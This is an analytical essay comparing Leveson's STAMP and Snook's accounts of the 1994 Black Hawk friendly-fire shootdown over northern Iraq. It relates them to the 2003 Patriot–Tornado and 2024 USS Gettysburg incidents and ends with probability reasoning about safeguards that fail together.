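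### Safety as a control problem

STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for a system to be safe. The basic constraint in Provide Comfort was that nobody fires at friendly aircraft. A person, machine or organization that enforces a constraint is called a controller.

A controller sends commands to the process it controls and gets feedback about the results. It also needs a process model, which is a representation of the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's process model is simple: the room's temperature, the set temperature, and the rule that heating warms the room. If its sensor is in a cold draft, the thermostat will overheat the room while working as designed. A fighter pilot's process model is much larger and includes who is in the airspace, what their aircraft look like, and what the rules require.

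Leveson distinguishes four kinds of inadequate control. A controller can give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. It is also possible that nobody carries out a correct command. The analyst then looks for the reason, such as bad instructions from above, an unsafe procedure, a wrong process model or missing feedback.

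Problems also arise when two controllers share a process or work on either side of a boundary. Leveson takes an example from the accident researcher Jacques Leplat, who described an iron and steel plant where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

Most controllers have another controller above them, which sends down orders, rules and resources and receives reports. A general cannot watch every cockpit, so he depends on those reports as a thermostat depends on its sensor. In STAMP an accident therefore has no single root cause, and the analyst has to explain why each level failed to enforce its constraints.

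### The shootdown at five levels

The table condenses the two analyses.

| Level | Safety constraint | Inadequate control | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and weapons | Nobody fires weapons at friendly aircraft | Missiles hit two friendly helicopters whose crews could not hear the fighters | Incompatible radio use; mountains; unexplained IFF results |
| Pilots | Fighter pilots know who is in the zone and follow the rules of engagement | They misidentified the helicopters and fired without asking for guidance | Wrong process models of the airspace, the Black Hawk and perhaps the rules |
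| AWACS crew and Airborne Command Element | They track every aircraft in the zone, warn fighters about friendly ones and enforce the rules | Nobody gave a warning or stopped the attack | Unclear duties; no procedures for helicopters; a belief that helicopters stayed near Zakhu |
| Air component and Army center | Everyone has consistent procedures, compatible equipment and accurate flight information | Fighter pilots got no helicopter times and did not hear about the exception to the entry rule | No working channel between the two organizations; nobody checked practice |
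| Task force commander | Someone coordinates the helicopters with the other aircraft and keeps that coordination working | He did not repair the gap | He believed that the coordination was working |

In her analysis of the lowest level, Leveson explains why the facts that matter depend on the purpose of the investigation. Someone looking for a culprit could ignore the helicopters' wrong frequency, because the incompatible radios would have prevented contact anyway, but preventing another accident requires fixing both problems.

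The pilots had a poor process model of the Black Hawk. Only 5 percent of the slides in their last recognition training showed helicopters. Nobody had taught them that Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan, while the Black Hawks were green.

The pilots' process model of the airspace was also wrong, and Leveson's simple explanation is that they believed what they were told. Most of her evidence concerns what they were not told about the helicopters, the same omissions that misled them in Snook's account. But two documents wrongly indicated that the F-15s would be the first aircraft in: the rule that fighters entered first, and the timeline that pilots carried on their knees, which listed the F-15s as the first flight.

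However, the officer who ran the weekly squadron meetings testified that he regularly warned crews that any helicopter they found was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. He told them, "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong." If his testimony is accurate, the pilots had reason to doubt their understanding of the situation that morning.

Another safeguard was separation by height. Fighters were supposed to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. But the rules of engagement required pilots to identify a target by eye, and they could hardly identify these helicopters from 10,000 feet. According to Piper's account of a hearing, the task force commander testified that any exception to the height limit needed his approval. A request from the lead pilot would have given everyone time to check. No other account treats the descent as a violation, and investigators never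 established whether the pilots knew about the limit.

Leveson also reports that the wingman changed his testimony. He first said that he could not identify the helicopters as Hinds, but about six months later he told a hearing that he could. The first statement is easier to believe because it was more damaging to him, but the change makes his account of what he saw less reliable.

### What the AWACS crew thought its job was

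Since September 1993, the task force had required AWACS coverage for any helicopter flight outside the security zone. The night before the shootdown, the Army commander at Zakhu asked to fly without it, and a senior task force officer refused. On 14 April the Black Hawk crews reported to the AWACS and gave their destination in code, so they had good reason to think they were under its control. But the Airborne Command Element testified that he thought the AWACS tracked the helicopters "only as a courtesy".

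The controllers thought much the same. The tanker controller testified that an instructor had told the crew about the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." The simulator exercise that should have prepared the crew did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. The helicopter crews reported their route using the Delta Point system, a list of code names for places. At the Senior Director's trial, his lawyers could not find any AWACS crew member at Tinker who had ever used it.

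This helps explain why nobody looked up "Lima". The enroute controller thought that helicopters stayed close to the border, so their exact destination did not seem important. On most days, his belief had been accurate enough to cause no trouble.

The Airborne Command Element also could not properly read his radar display. He testified that he had "no idea what those little blips mean" and that he assumed the helicopters had landed in the security zone. He said he stayed silent after the lead pilot called "engaged" because, from his time as a crewman on F-111 bombers, he thought the word meant that the pilots were going down for a visual check.

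This explanation is hard to accept in full, although different flying communities do use words differently. The lead pilot had already reported seeing two Hinds when he made the call, and the Airborne Command Element had flown 125 combat missions and held his post for four months. The Airborne Command Element's trouble with the display is more believable. It is also more useful to know about, because the operation had put him on the AWACS to make decisions from an up-to-date picture and apparently nobody had made sure he could read it.

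### How did the commander come to believe that everyone had the helicopter times?

The loop around the task force commander shows how someone can get a false picture from accurate observations. He had to control the exchange of flight information between the Army center and the air component. His commands were the orders, plans and staff posts that made people share the information. He needed feedback to know whether they were sharing it.

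The F-16 squadrons did get the helicopters' flight details. F-16s often flew low, where they might collide with a helicopter, so the squadrons' staff officers asked the Joint Operations and Intelligence Center at Incirlik for the details. The officers collected them from a mail pickup point and passed them on in their daily briefings. F-15s rarely flew low, and the F-15 planners, whose squadron was just across the street, did not ask for the details.

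The task force commander was an active F-16 pilot and attended the F-16 briefings. He saw the Black Hawk times there, thought they were part of the daily Air Tasking Order, and assumed that every squadron had them. But the F-16 squadron had the times only because it had asked for them, and other squadrons might not have done so.

He also flew regularly as a passenger on the Black Hawks. He heard their crews report positions and routes to the AWACS and took this as evidence that the AWACS was following them. He testified that he thought the Delta Point system was standard on every AWACS mission. He could hear the crews send the reports, but he could not tell from this that the AWACS controllers did not use the code names.

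Leveson and colleagues point out that the operation had no formal feedback or audits to correct this picture. An inspector could have compared the papers that the F-15 and F-16 pilots carried, or asked an AWACS controller where "Lima" was. An F-15 pilot on the commander's staff might also have noticed the difference between the briefings, but the 17th Air Force had turned down the commander's requests for one.

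The task force commander knew about the flight to Irbil. On 12 April the head of the Army center asked permission to fly there and to another town, Salah ad Din, and the commander approved the request on 13 April. The operations center sent his approval to the Army center and that evening received an updated schedule naming both destinations. None of this reached the air component, the Mission Director or the Airborne Command Element. Leveson says the information went up to the task force staff but not across or back down.

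The commander thought the information reached the pilots automatically, so he had no reason to make a special call about the flight. This belief was also his best defense when the Air Force investigated him after the shootdown. But his explanation doesn't depend only on his own account of what he thought, because the F-16 squadrons' arrangement existed and he flew with them.

Leveson writes that the operation ignored some of the feedback it had, such as the helicopter pilots' complaints about fighters locking radar onto them. But the commander could not have learned from those complaints alone that his F-15 pilots lacked the helicopter times. He needed feedback on his belief that they had the times.

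### What is asynchronous evolution?

Asynchronous evolution means that one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. Leveson takes the term from Leplat. The European Ariane 5 rocket, for example, flew a different trajectory from its predecessor but kept the older rocket's navigation software, which assumed the old trajectory. The rocket was lost shortly after launch.

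In September 1991, the Provide Comfort task force gained aircraft and lost much of its ground force. The reorganization removed the officer who coordinated the Army center with the air component, and nobody took over his duties. The task force also had to rewrite its July 1991 operations plan. The Board found that work on the revision had started, but found no evidence that it was finished by 1994. By then, key staff either did not know about the 1991 plan, which much of the Airspace Control Order was based on, or thought it was too old to apply.

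Leveson also reports that a member of the task force staff actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air component until January 1994. This may explain why the operation ran for more than two years without a disaster, even if the gap opened in 1991. The helicopter detachment stopped sending anyone to the air component's weekly scheduling meetings in December 1993. A new Army liaison officer arrived in April 1994, but he did not yet fully understand how the Army center fitted into the operation.

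Abolishing the post therefore seems to have removed the formal duty, while individuals informally kept doing at least part of the coordination until about three months before the shootdown. This fits the operation's long safe record better than a complete break in 1991 does. The loss of a post can be hard to notice because the damage may appear only when the last person who remembers the job leaves.

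The Mode I codes are an even clearer example. About two years before the shootdown, the air component began to require a different code inside the no-fly zone and announced the change in the daily Air Tasking Order. But units at Incirlik received a printed version of the order by messenger, while Army helicopter operations at Diyarbakir received an electronic version. The two were identical except that the Army's version omitted the second code.

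Leveson takes this from Snook, and it explains why the Black Hawk pilots did not know their code was wrong. They were following the only instructions they had. Asynchronous evolution describes their use of the outside code better than practical drift does, because it can happen while everyone follows the instructions they have.

### Where do Leveson and Snook disagree?

Leveson uses much of Snook's research but disputes some of his explanations. Snook considers the failure of the enroute controller's console an important link in the chain of events because the controller had to move away from the no-fly-zone controller, which interfered with their communication. Leveson replies that the enroute controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two men sat side by side. She accepts that they might have talked more if they had sat together, but says there is no guarantee. Even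 if they had talked, the enroute controller could not have told his colleague where the helicopters were, because he wrongly thought they were near the border.

Her reply is convincing about the formal handover. But she also writes that nobody made the no-fly-zone controller aware of the helicopters' flight in the zone, and the Board's timeline contradicts this. He had seen them on his own display, and about a minute after the fighters entered the zone, he asked whether he could remove the helicopters' symbols. He therefore knew about the helicopters, so the new seating did not keep him from learning of them.

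The last few minutes offer a better argument for Snook's view. The enroute controller was trying to identify returns near the helicopters' position while the no-fly-zone controller was telling the F-15s "hits there". If they had been sitting together, they might have realized they were looking at the same aircraft. This is plausible but impossible to check. The broken console may have removed one last chance to catch the mistake, but repairing it would not have given anyone a clear duty to track the helicopters.

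Leveson and Snook also disagree about the crew's training. Snook stresses that this crew had never trained together as a team. Leveson finds this unconvincing because experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about helicopters. The instructor's advice to ignore helicopters supports her view. More practice together might have made the crew quicker to speak up, but it could also have taught them the same bad habit.

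Snook and Leveson also differ on remedies. Snook expects stricter rules to produce more drift. Leveson wants designers to record the assumptions behind each safety rule, check them before changing anything, and audit practice to see whether they still hold. Some of the changes after the shootdown fit her approach. Helicopter crews had to confirm radio contact at least every 20 minutes and report each landing, and the AWACS crew had to broadcast the helicopters' positions to other aircraft periodically. Because landings were reported, the AWACS crew had much less reason to assume that helicopters had landed just because they had disappeared from the display.

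But Snook expects people to drop repetitive steps like these after a few quiet months. It would take audits to catch that, and the audits could lapse too.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Leveson also rejects the two theories that Snook combined. Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, criticize Perrow's focus on redundancy and argue that designers need not foresee every possible accident. A ship carries lifeboats, for instance, even though nobody can list every way it might sink.

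They criticize high-reliability theory more harshly. They argue that its supporters studied fairly simple, loosely coupled and well-understood systems, and so have little to teach about the difficult cases. These supporters themselves described organizations with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that engineers had not completely resolved.

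The criticism of safety goals is more relevant to the shootdown. Dulac and colleagues say that an aircraft carrier's crew can easily put safety first in peacetime, when it can cancel flights in bad weather, but that in war safety competes with the mission. They also warn against confusing reliability with safety, because employees can do their jobs reliably and still make the whole system more dangerous.

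The F-15 pilots had to stop hostile aircraft and spare friendly ones, and these goals could conflict. They found, intercepted and destroyed their targets efficiently, and a squadron that measured only those skills would have called them reliable. The paper's argument about technical uncertainty fits the shootdown less well. Apart from the IFF replies, little about the technology was mysterious, and the helicopter pilots had already complained that they could not talk to the fighters. The people running the operation knew enough to fix that problem but did not act on what they knew.

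### Does STAMP predict accidents or only classify them?

Leveson writes that nearly all the types of cause in her classification appear in the shootdown, and that most accidents involve many of them. This makes the classification a good checklist but weaker as evidence for her theory. If an analyst can find missing feedback and confused duties in almost any organization, finding them does not show that they cause accidents. The theory of practical drift has the same problem.

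Leveson intends STAMP for use before accidents, and describes hazard analysis as investigating an accident before it occurs. If an analyst had examined Provide Comfort in March 1994, the method would probably have led him to ask who tracked the helicopters, how their schedules reached the F-15 pilots and what happened when radio contact was lost. The answers would have been alarming, but he would also have found many other gaps, and STAMP gives no probability for any of them. Leveson regards that as a strength, since she doubts anyone can calculate meaningful probabilities for software, management and human decisions. A commander with limited staff would still have needed some way to decide which gap to close first.

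Leveson also reports in her book that her new methods have proved more effective, cheaper and easier to use than existing ones, but she is judging her own work. A stronger test would be to have analysts rank the weak points of many ongoing operations, then compare the rankings with later near misses.

### Does hindsight choose the constraints?

Some of Leveson's constraints are so broad that any friendly-fire accident would violate them. For example, one requires the guidelines for the rules of engagement to be capable of preventing friendly fire "in all types of situations". Saying that the operation violated this constraint adds nothing to the fact that the accident happened.

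Other constraints are specific enough to check in advance. An inspector could have found out before 14 April whether pilots received accurate information about scheduled flights, or whether Army and Air Force crews could talk to each other. Several constraints also matched rules the operation already had, such as the requirement for AWACS coverage. These give STAMP more explanatory value because they identify weaknesses that would have existed even without the shootdown.

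Hindsight also affects which hazard an analyst chooses to study. Leveson analyzes the operation as a structure for preventing friendly fire, but its crews also had to stop Iraqi aircraft from attacking the Kurds. If the F-15 pilots had waited for guidance and a real Hind had attacked a village, an analyst might have listed constraints against acting too slowly. Leveson can fairly answer that friendly fire was a well-known danger and that commanders wrote the rules to slow engagements down. But a full analysis before the event would have had to weigh the two dangers against each other.

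Leveson's objection to event chains also applies to STAMP, because the analyst still chooses where the system ends and which relationships to include. For example, she mentions defense cuts and heavy demands on AWACS crews but treats them as background and does not examine the decisions that produced them. STAMP reduces the temptation to stop at the pilots, but it does not specify how far beyond them the analysis should go.

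### Did STAMP reveal more than the other accounts?

Leveson claims that STAMP analyses are more complete than most accident reports. Her chapter on the shootdown is broader than the Board's summary of causes or the two breakdowns in crew performance that the Air Force task force identified. But she built it from the Board's report, GAO's review, and the books by Snook and Piper. Snook had already traced the two versions of the Air Tasking Order and the F-16 squadrons' private source of helicopter times, and Piper had learned at the hearings that the Black Hawks stayed on the enroute frequency as a safety measure.

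Leveson acknowledges this debt, and writes that her fuller analysis was possible only because people outside the military refused to accept the official explanation. She mainly added the connections between these facts. For example, the helicopter times in the F-16 briefings explain why the man responsible for coordination did not know that it had broken down, once they are treated as part of a control loop rather than as a curious detail in a chain of events.

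The method might also have helped the original investigators. According to Piper, the Board produced 21 volumes of evidence but never asked the task force commander about the helicopters' radio frequency. An investigator who had to explain each level by the one above it would have had good reason to ask him. But because Leveson started with the other investigators' findings, her analysis cannot show whether STAMP would have uncovered more than their methods did. Testing that would require separate teams to apply different methods to the same raw testimony.

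## Have later friendly-fire shootdowns followed the same pattern?

Snook and Leveson both drew general lessons from a single accident. Later shootdowns partly test those lessons, and two are well documented in public sources. In 2003 a US Army missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. The people who fired relied far more on computers and data links than the F-15 pilots had, and in both cases investigators concluded that some of the equipment was faulty.

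### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Patriot is an air defense system whose radar and computers track missiles and aircraft and help a crew on the ground decide which to shoot down. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun to descend toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, killing both crew members.

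The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the target by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defense.

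The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It did not report that the computer had applied its criteria wrongly. The classifier therefore worked as specified, but the specification did not suit airspace where friendly jets were landing.

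A missing IFF reply was also one of the computer's criteria. When the crew interrogated the target and got no reply, they may have taken this as separate confirmation, although the computer had probably already counted it. The lead F-15 pilot may similarly have counted other people's silence more than once.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or how to spot false alarms. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The F-15 pilots might also have saved the victims by waiting, but they had much more time than the Patriot crew and broke a reporting rule. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, which the board concluded were too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

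The board also inferred that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. Ground crew had checked Mode IV successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had stopped working.

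A radio check after takeoff might have revealed the fault. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended one for every aircraft, along with a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Provide Comfort had introduced much the same check nine years earlier, within days of the Black Hawk shootdown. British aircraft flew in that operation too, but the check evidently did not become standard practice.

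The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They also had no Mode I codes, which all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the poor communications might explain why. It counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they would have helped only if the Tornado's fault was limited to Mode IV. The board's own theory was a power failure, which would presumably have disabled every mode.

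It is harder to say who had the correct information. The Tornado's crew knew who they were, and planners had a record of the mission. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognize the aircraft as friendly, even without IFF. But its public summary does not identify anyone at headquarters who was following this Tornado and knew the battery was about to fire. In 1994, by contrast, the AWACS crew had friendly replies on their displays and were already talking to the pilots.

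Separate planning also contributed. The Tornado's crew kept to the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations and range.

### What officials made of the Tornado's loss

The two governments announced their findings on the same day in May 2004. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that a transponder failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that no single cause was to blame.

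Both statements fit the evidence, and each begins with the other country's part in the accident. The British findings are fuller because the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the Tornado's own IFF and misleading instructions to aircrews about flying without it.

In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. McCarthy (2013) summarizes the report in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that applies STAMP to the Tornado case. Patriot crews successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but there were three friendly-fire incidents. Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had found a robust fix. Before the war, the military therefore had reason to distrust a missing Mode IV reply.

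The Science Board also thought Patriot was too automated for this war. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, which would leave a crew little time to think. But in 30 days coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy one. If such a system misidentified one flight in 5,000 as a threat, it would raise about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the nine real missiles, and a crew that always trusted it would be wrong almost half the time. The Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

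### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

In December 2024, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed the group's air defense. Early on 22 December, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, the cruiser's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 Super Hornet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired a missile at it. Both aviators survived, having ejected just before the missile hit.

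About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy blacked out much of the report before releasing it in December 2025, so some of the reasoning behind its conclusions is still secret.

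Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions and other tactical data, had been unreliable for weeks. It failed for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shooting. The cruiser's IFF also had intermittent faults, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*: its data went stale, some replies did not appear on the display, and it did not always match replies to the tracks that ships shared.

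The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the crew fired. The E-2D Hawkeye overhead, a carrier-based radar aircraft roughly equivalent to an AWACS, also had radar problems.

Gettysburg had too many faults to be an example of an accident without component failure, but the faults were especially dangerous because the people on watch did not know about all of them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators had taken over the watch and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. An operator who doesn't know that IFF is broken will treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy instead of ignoring it. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, which in Leveson's terms means the crew had a wrong process model of their own ship.

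The cruiser's crew also knew too little about what the rest of the group was doing. Gettysburg had operated with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined them a few days before the shootdown. A strike group official told investigators that the group's joint training at sea should have lasted longer than two days, because the group had rushed from one exercise to the next without learning from any of them.

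The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defense briefing for that night, but it lacked full approval and did not reach every unit. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors about it.

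As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets that the ship fired at were therefore labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

This is the closest parallel with 1994, when the AWACS crew also wrongly concluded that friendly aircraft they had been tracking were on the ground.

People elsewhere in the strike group had better information. The Super Hornets were approaching the carrier to land, so the carrier's crew presumably knew they were in the air. At about the time of the first shot, the group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified a cruise missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order anyone to hold or cease fire. A faster order probably could not have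 saved the first jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. But the delay left the third jet at risk, and TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

### Whom and what did the Navy blame?

The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention faulty equipment, which makes the accident look more like the 1994 shootdown than it was. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships other than cruisers. They also said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the automated combat system on Gettysburg and many other warships.

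Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. But they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him recover. That makes their judgment of his decision seem harsh, because he did not necessarily have all the information available on the ship. Investigators also thought he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew beforehand, which is a fairer criticism than blaming him only for the last decision.

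They also criticized people above and below him for not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the shootdown but has not published what it did about anyone else.

### Where the resemblance ends

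In all three accidents, the people who fired lacked reliable information about the friendly aircraft near them and treated a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Warnings had also preceded each accident. Helicopter pilots had complained about the fighters, Mode IV had done badly in exercises, and sailors on Gettysburg had seen the IFF fail repeatedly.

But equipment played a different role in the later shootdowns. The RAF board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, so repairing one part would probably have saved its crew. Properly working IFF would probably have protected the Super Hornets as well. By contrast, there is no known part whose repair would have saved the Black Hawks.

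Even so, repairing the fault would have removed only that night's immediate cause. A Patriot crew with broad criteria, poor communications and a minute to decide would still have been a danger to the next aircraft with a broken transponder. The faults in 2003 and 2024 were most dangerous when no one who needed to know about them did, and when nobody could confirm an aircraft's identity another way.

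The shooters' circumstances also differed. The F-15 pilots were not under attack and had time to look again. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming at them, and Gettysburg's crew thought one was attacking their group. Rules that slowed engagement were a sensible remedy over northern Iraq, but they could get people killed on a ship facing real missiles. Better information about friendly aircraft would have helped all three crews without slowing them down.

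### The American losses of 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that Kuwait had acknowledged this (JNS, *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*). The six people aboard the jets ejected and survived. The Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

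Central Command also announced an investigation into the cause. Without official findings on the state of the IFF equipment or on who knew where the F-15Es were, the case cannot be used as evidence for or against a pattern. The same is true of an F-16 lost off Oman on 4 December 2026. Central Command is still investigating the cause of that loss, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026).

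### How much can three accidents show?

| Accident | Component faults | Interaction failures | Who had better information | Why it did not reach the shooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | One AWACS console; IFF results unexplained | Helicopters outside the fighters' plan; incompatible radio use; unclear duties on the AWACS | AWACS crew, on their displays | Nobody warned the pilots |
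| Tornado, 2003 | Tornado's IFF (inferred) | Classification criteria too broad for the airspace; return procedures ignored the batteries; battery deployed before its communications equipment | Tornado's crew and planners; possibly battalion headquarters | Weak link to headquarters; about a minute to decide |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Link 16 outages; IFF faults; E-2D radar trouble | New watch unaware of the IFF fault; cruiser left out of planning; little joint training | The jets' crews; presumably the carrier's crew | Unacknowledged messages; belief that all aircraft had landed; late response to warnings |

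Some of these entries could go in a different column. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was missing rather than broken. A Navy official described Gettysburg's IFF trouble as partly a matter of "interoperability", or how well systems work together, so this apparent component fault may have been a failure in how pieces of software interacted.

The finding that someone had the correct information is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the victims of friendly fire almost always know who they are. It is more revealing if someone other than the victims had the information and could have reached the shooter in time. That was clearly true in the 1994 case and probably true in the Gettysburg case, but the public record of the Tornado case doesn't show whether it was true there.

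The three accidents are also a selected group, because they have detailed public findings that many others lack. McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado case adds little independent support for Leveson's theory, because Leveson supervised the thesis and it uses her method.

A better test would compare these accidents with similar situations in which nobody fired. The Red Sea campaign roughly allows this. More than 30 US warships fought in it, and an official said the IFF problem was "across the board". TWZ mentions no other ship that shot down a friendly aircraft, which suggests that the IFF problem alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. But the Navy has not published how many of those ships had as little joint training or as poor handovers between watches as Gettysburg, so the comparison cannot show that these explain why Gettysburg fired.

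## Why would testing each part separately have missed the danger?

Testing each part separately checks it only against its own specification. Most of the equipment over northern Iraq would have passed, and the lead F-15's interrogator did pass its bench tests after the accident. But parts that pass can still be dangerous together. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system and a controller on the ground gave conflicting instructions. One crew obeyed the system and the other obeyed the controller. Leveson points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the system or both had obeyed the controller. Separate tests of the system and the controller would presumably have found nothing wrong with either.

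Safeguards can have the same problem. Each may work on most days, yet all of them may fail on the same day.

### Five safeguards that fail together

After the shootdown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the operation had a series of safeguards, "some human, some procedural, some technical", according to GAO. Several fairly good safeguards add up to an excellent one only if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail.

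Suppose a hypothetical operation has five safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is (1/20)⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

Now suppose that on 1 occasion in 50, a shared condition raises each safeguard's chance of failure to 1 in 2. On those occasions, all five fail together 1 time in 32. Over all occasions, the chance of joint failure is 1/50 × 1/32 = 1/1,600, or about 6 in 10,000, which makes it about 2,000 times more likely than before.

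Someone who tested each safeguard separately would hardly notice the change, because its overall failure rate rises only from 5 to 5.9 percent, and it would take several thousand trials to tell those rates apart reliably. The higher rate also does little harm by itself, since five independent safeguards that each failed 5.9 percent of the time would all fail together only about 7 times in 10 million. Nearly all the added danger comes from the safeguards failing on the same occasions, which can't be measured by testing them one at a time.

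In 1994 the shared condition was that the fighter side did not know about the helicopters. The Air Tasking Order, the timeline on the pilots' knees, the morning briefing and the Airborne Command Element all failed to warn the F-15 pilots that Black Hawks would be in the zone. Leveson adds two more missed chances to warn them. A handwritten sheet of last-minute changes did not mention Black Hawks, and just after the engines started, the Mission Director radioed the lead pilot that nothing new had come in since the order was issued.

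The six checks were closer to one check repeated six times, because each depended on the Air Tasking Order or on someone knowing that it was incomplete.

The same ignorance made the later IFF checks and visual passes less reliable, because the pilots judged the results by what they expected to find. The wingman's check also depended on the lead pilot's. The wingman told investigators, "I expected to see Hinds based on the call my flight leader had made."

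This one condition does not explain every failure. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters had entered the zone, and a pilot's expectations cannot stop his interrogator from receiving a reply. The mountains were a second shared condition and affected the AWACS's radar, the helicopters' radios and perhaps the fighters' IFF checks.

With the invented numbers above, adding a sixth safeguard of the same kind would only halve the chance of joint failure, because it would fail half the time when the shared condition was present. Making the shared condition ten times rarer would cut the chance of joint failure to a tenth. This supports Dulac and colleagues, who rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. It also suggests commanders were right to start their corrections by putting the helicopters' flight times in the Air Tasking Order.

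### What could 50,000 safe hours show?

An operation with a 1 in 1,600 chance of disaster each day would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through 1,000 days without one. A long record without a disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Before the shootdown, Provide Comfort had flown for more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 50,000 hours is e^(−50,000r). This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/50,000, or one accident in every 16,700 hours. On 13 April 1994, the day before the shootdown, a statistician could therefore have said with 95 percent confidence that the rate of major accidents was no higher than that.

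But most of those hours had nothing to do with this danger. If, for illustration, only 1 percent of them had fighters searching the zone while Black Hawks were already deep inside it, that leaves 500 relevant hours. The bound for the dangerous situation is then about 1 accident in 170 hours, a risk few commanders would knowingly accept.

Even that calculation makes the record look better than it is. A thousand days contain only 24,000 hours, so the total of 50,000 must count each aircraft's hours separately. When 30 fighters fly for an hour in a zone with no helicopters, they add 30 hours to the record, but commanders learn nothing about how fighters and helicopters operate together. If we count days instead, 1,000 days without an accident give an upper bound on the accident rate of about one in 330 days, or roughly one a year.

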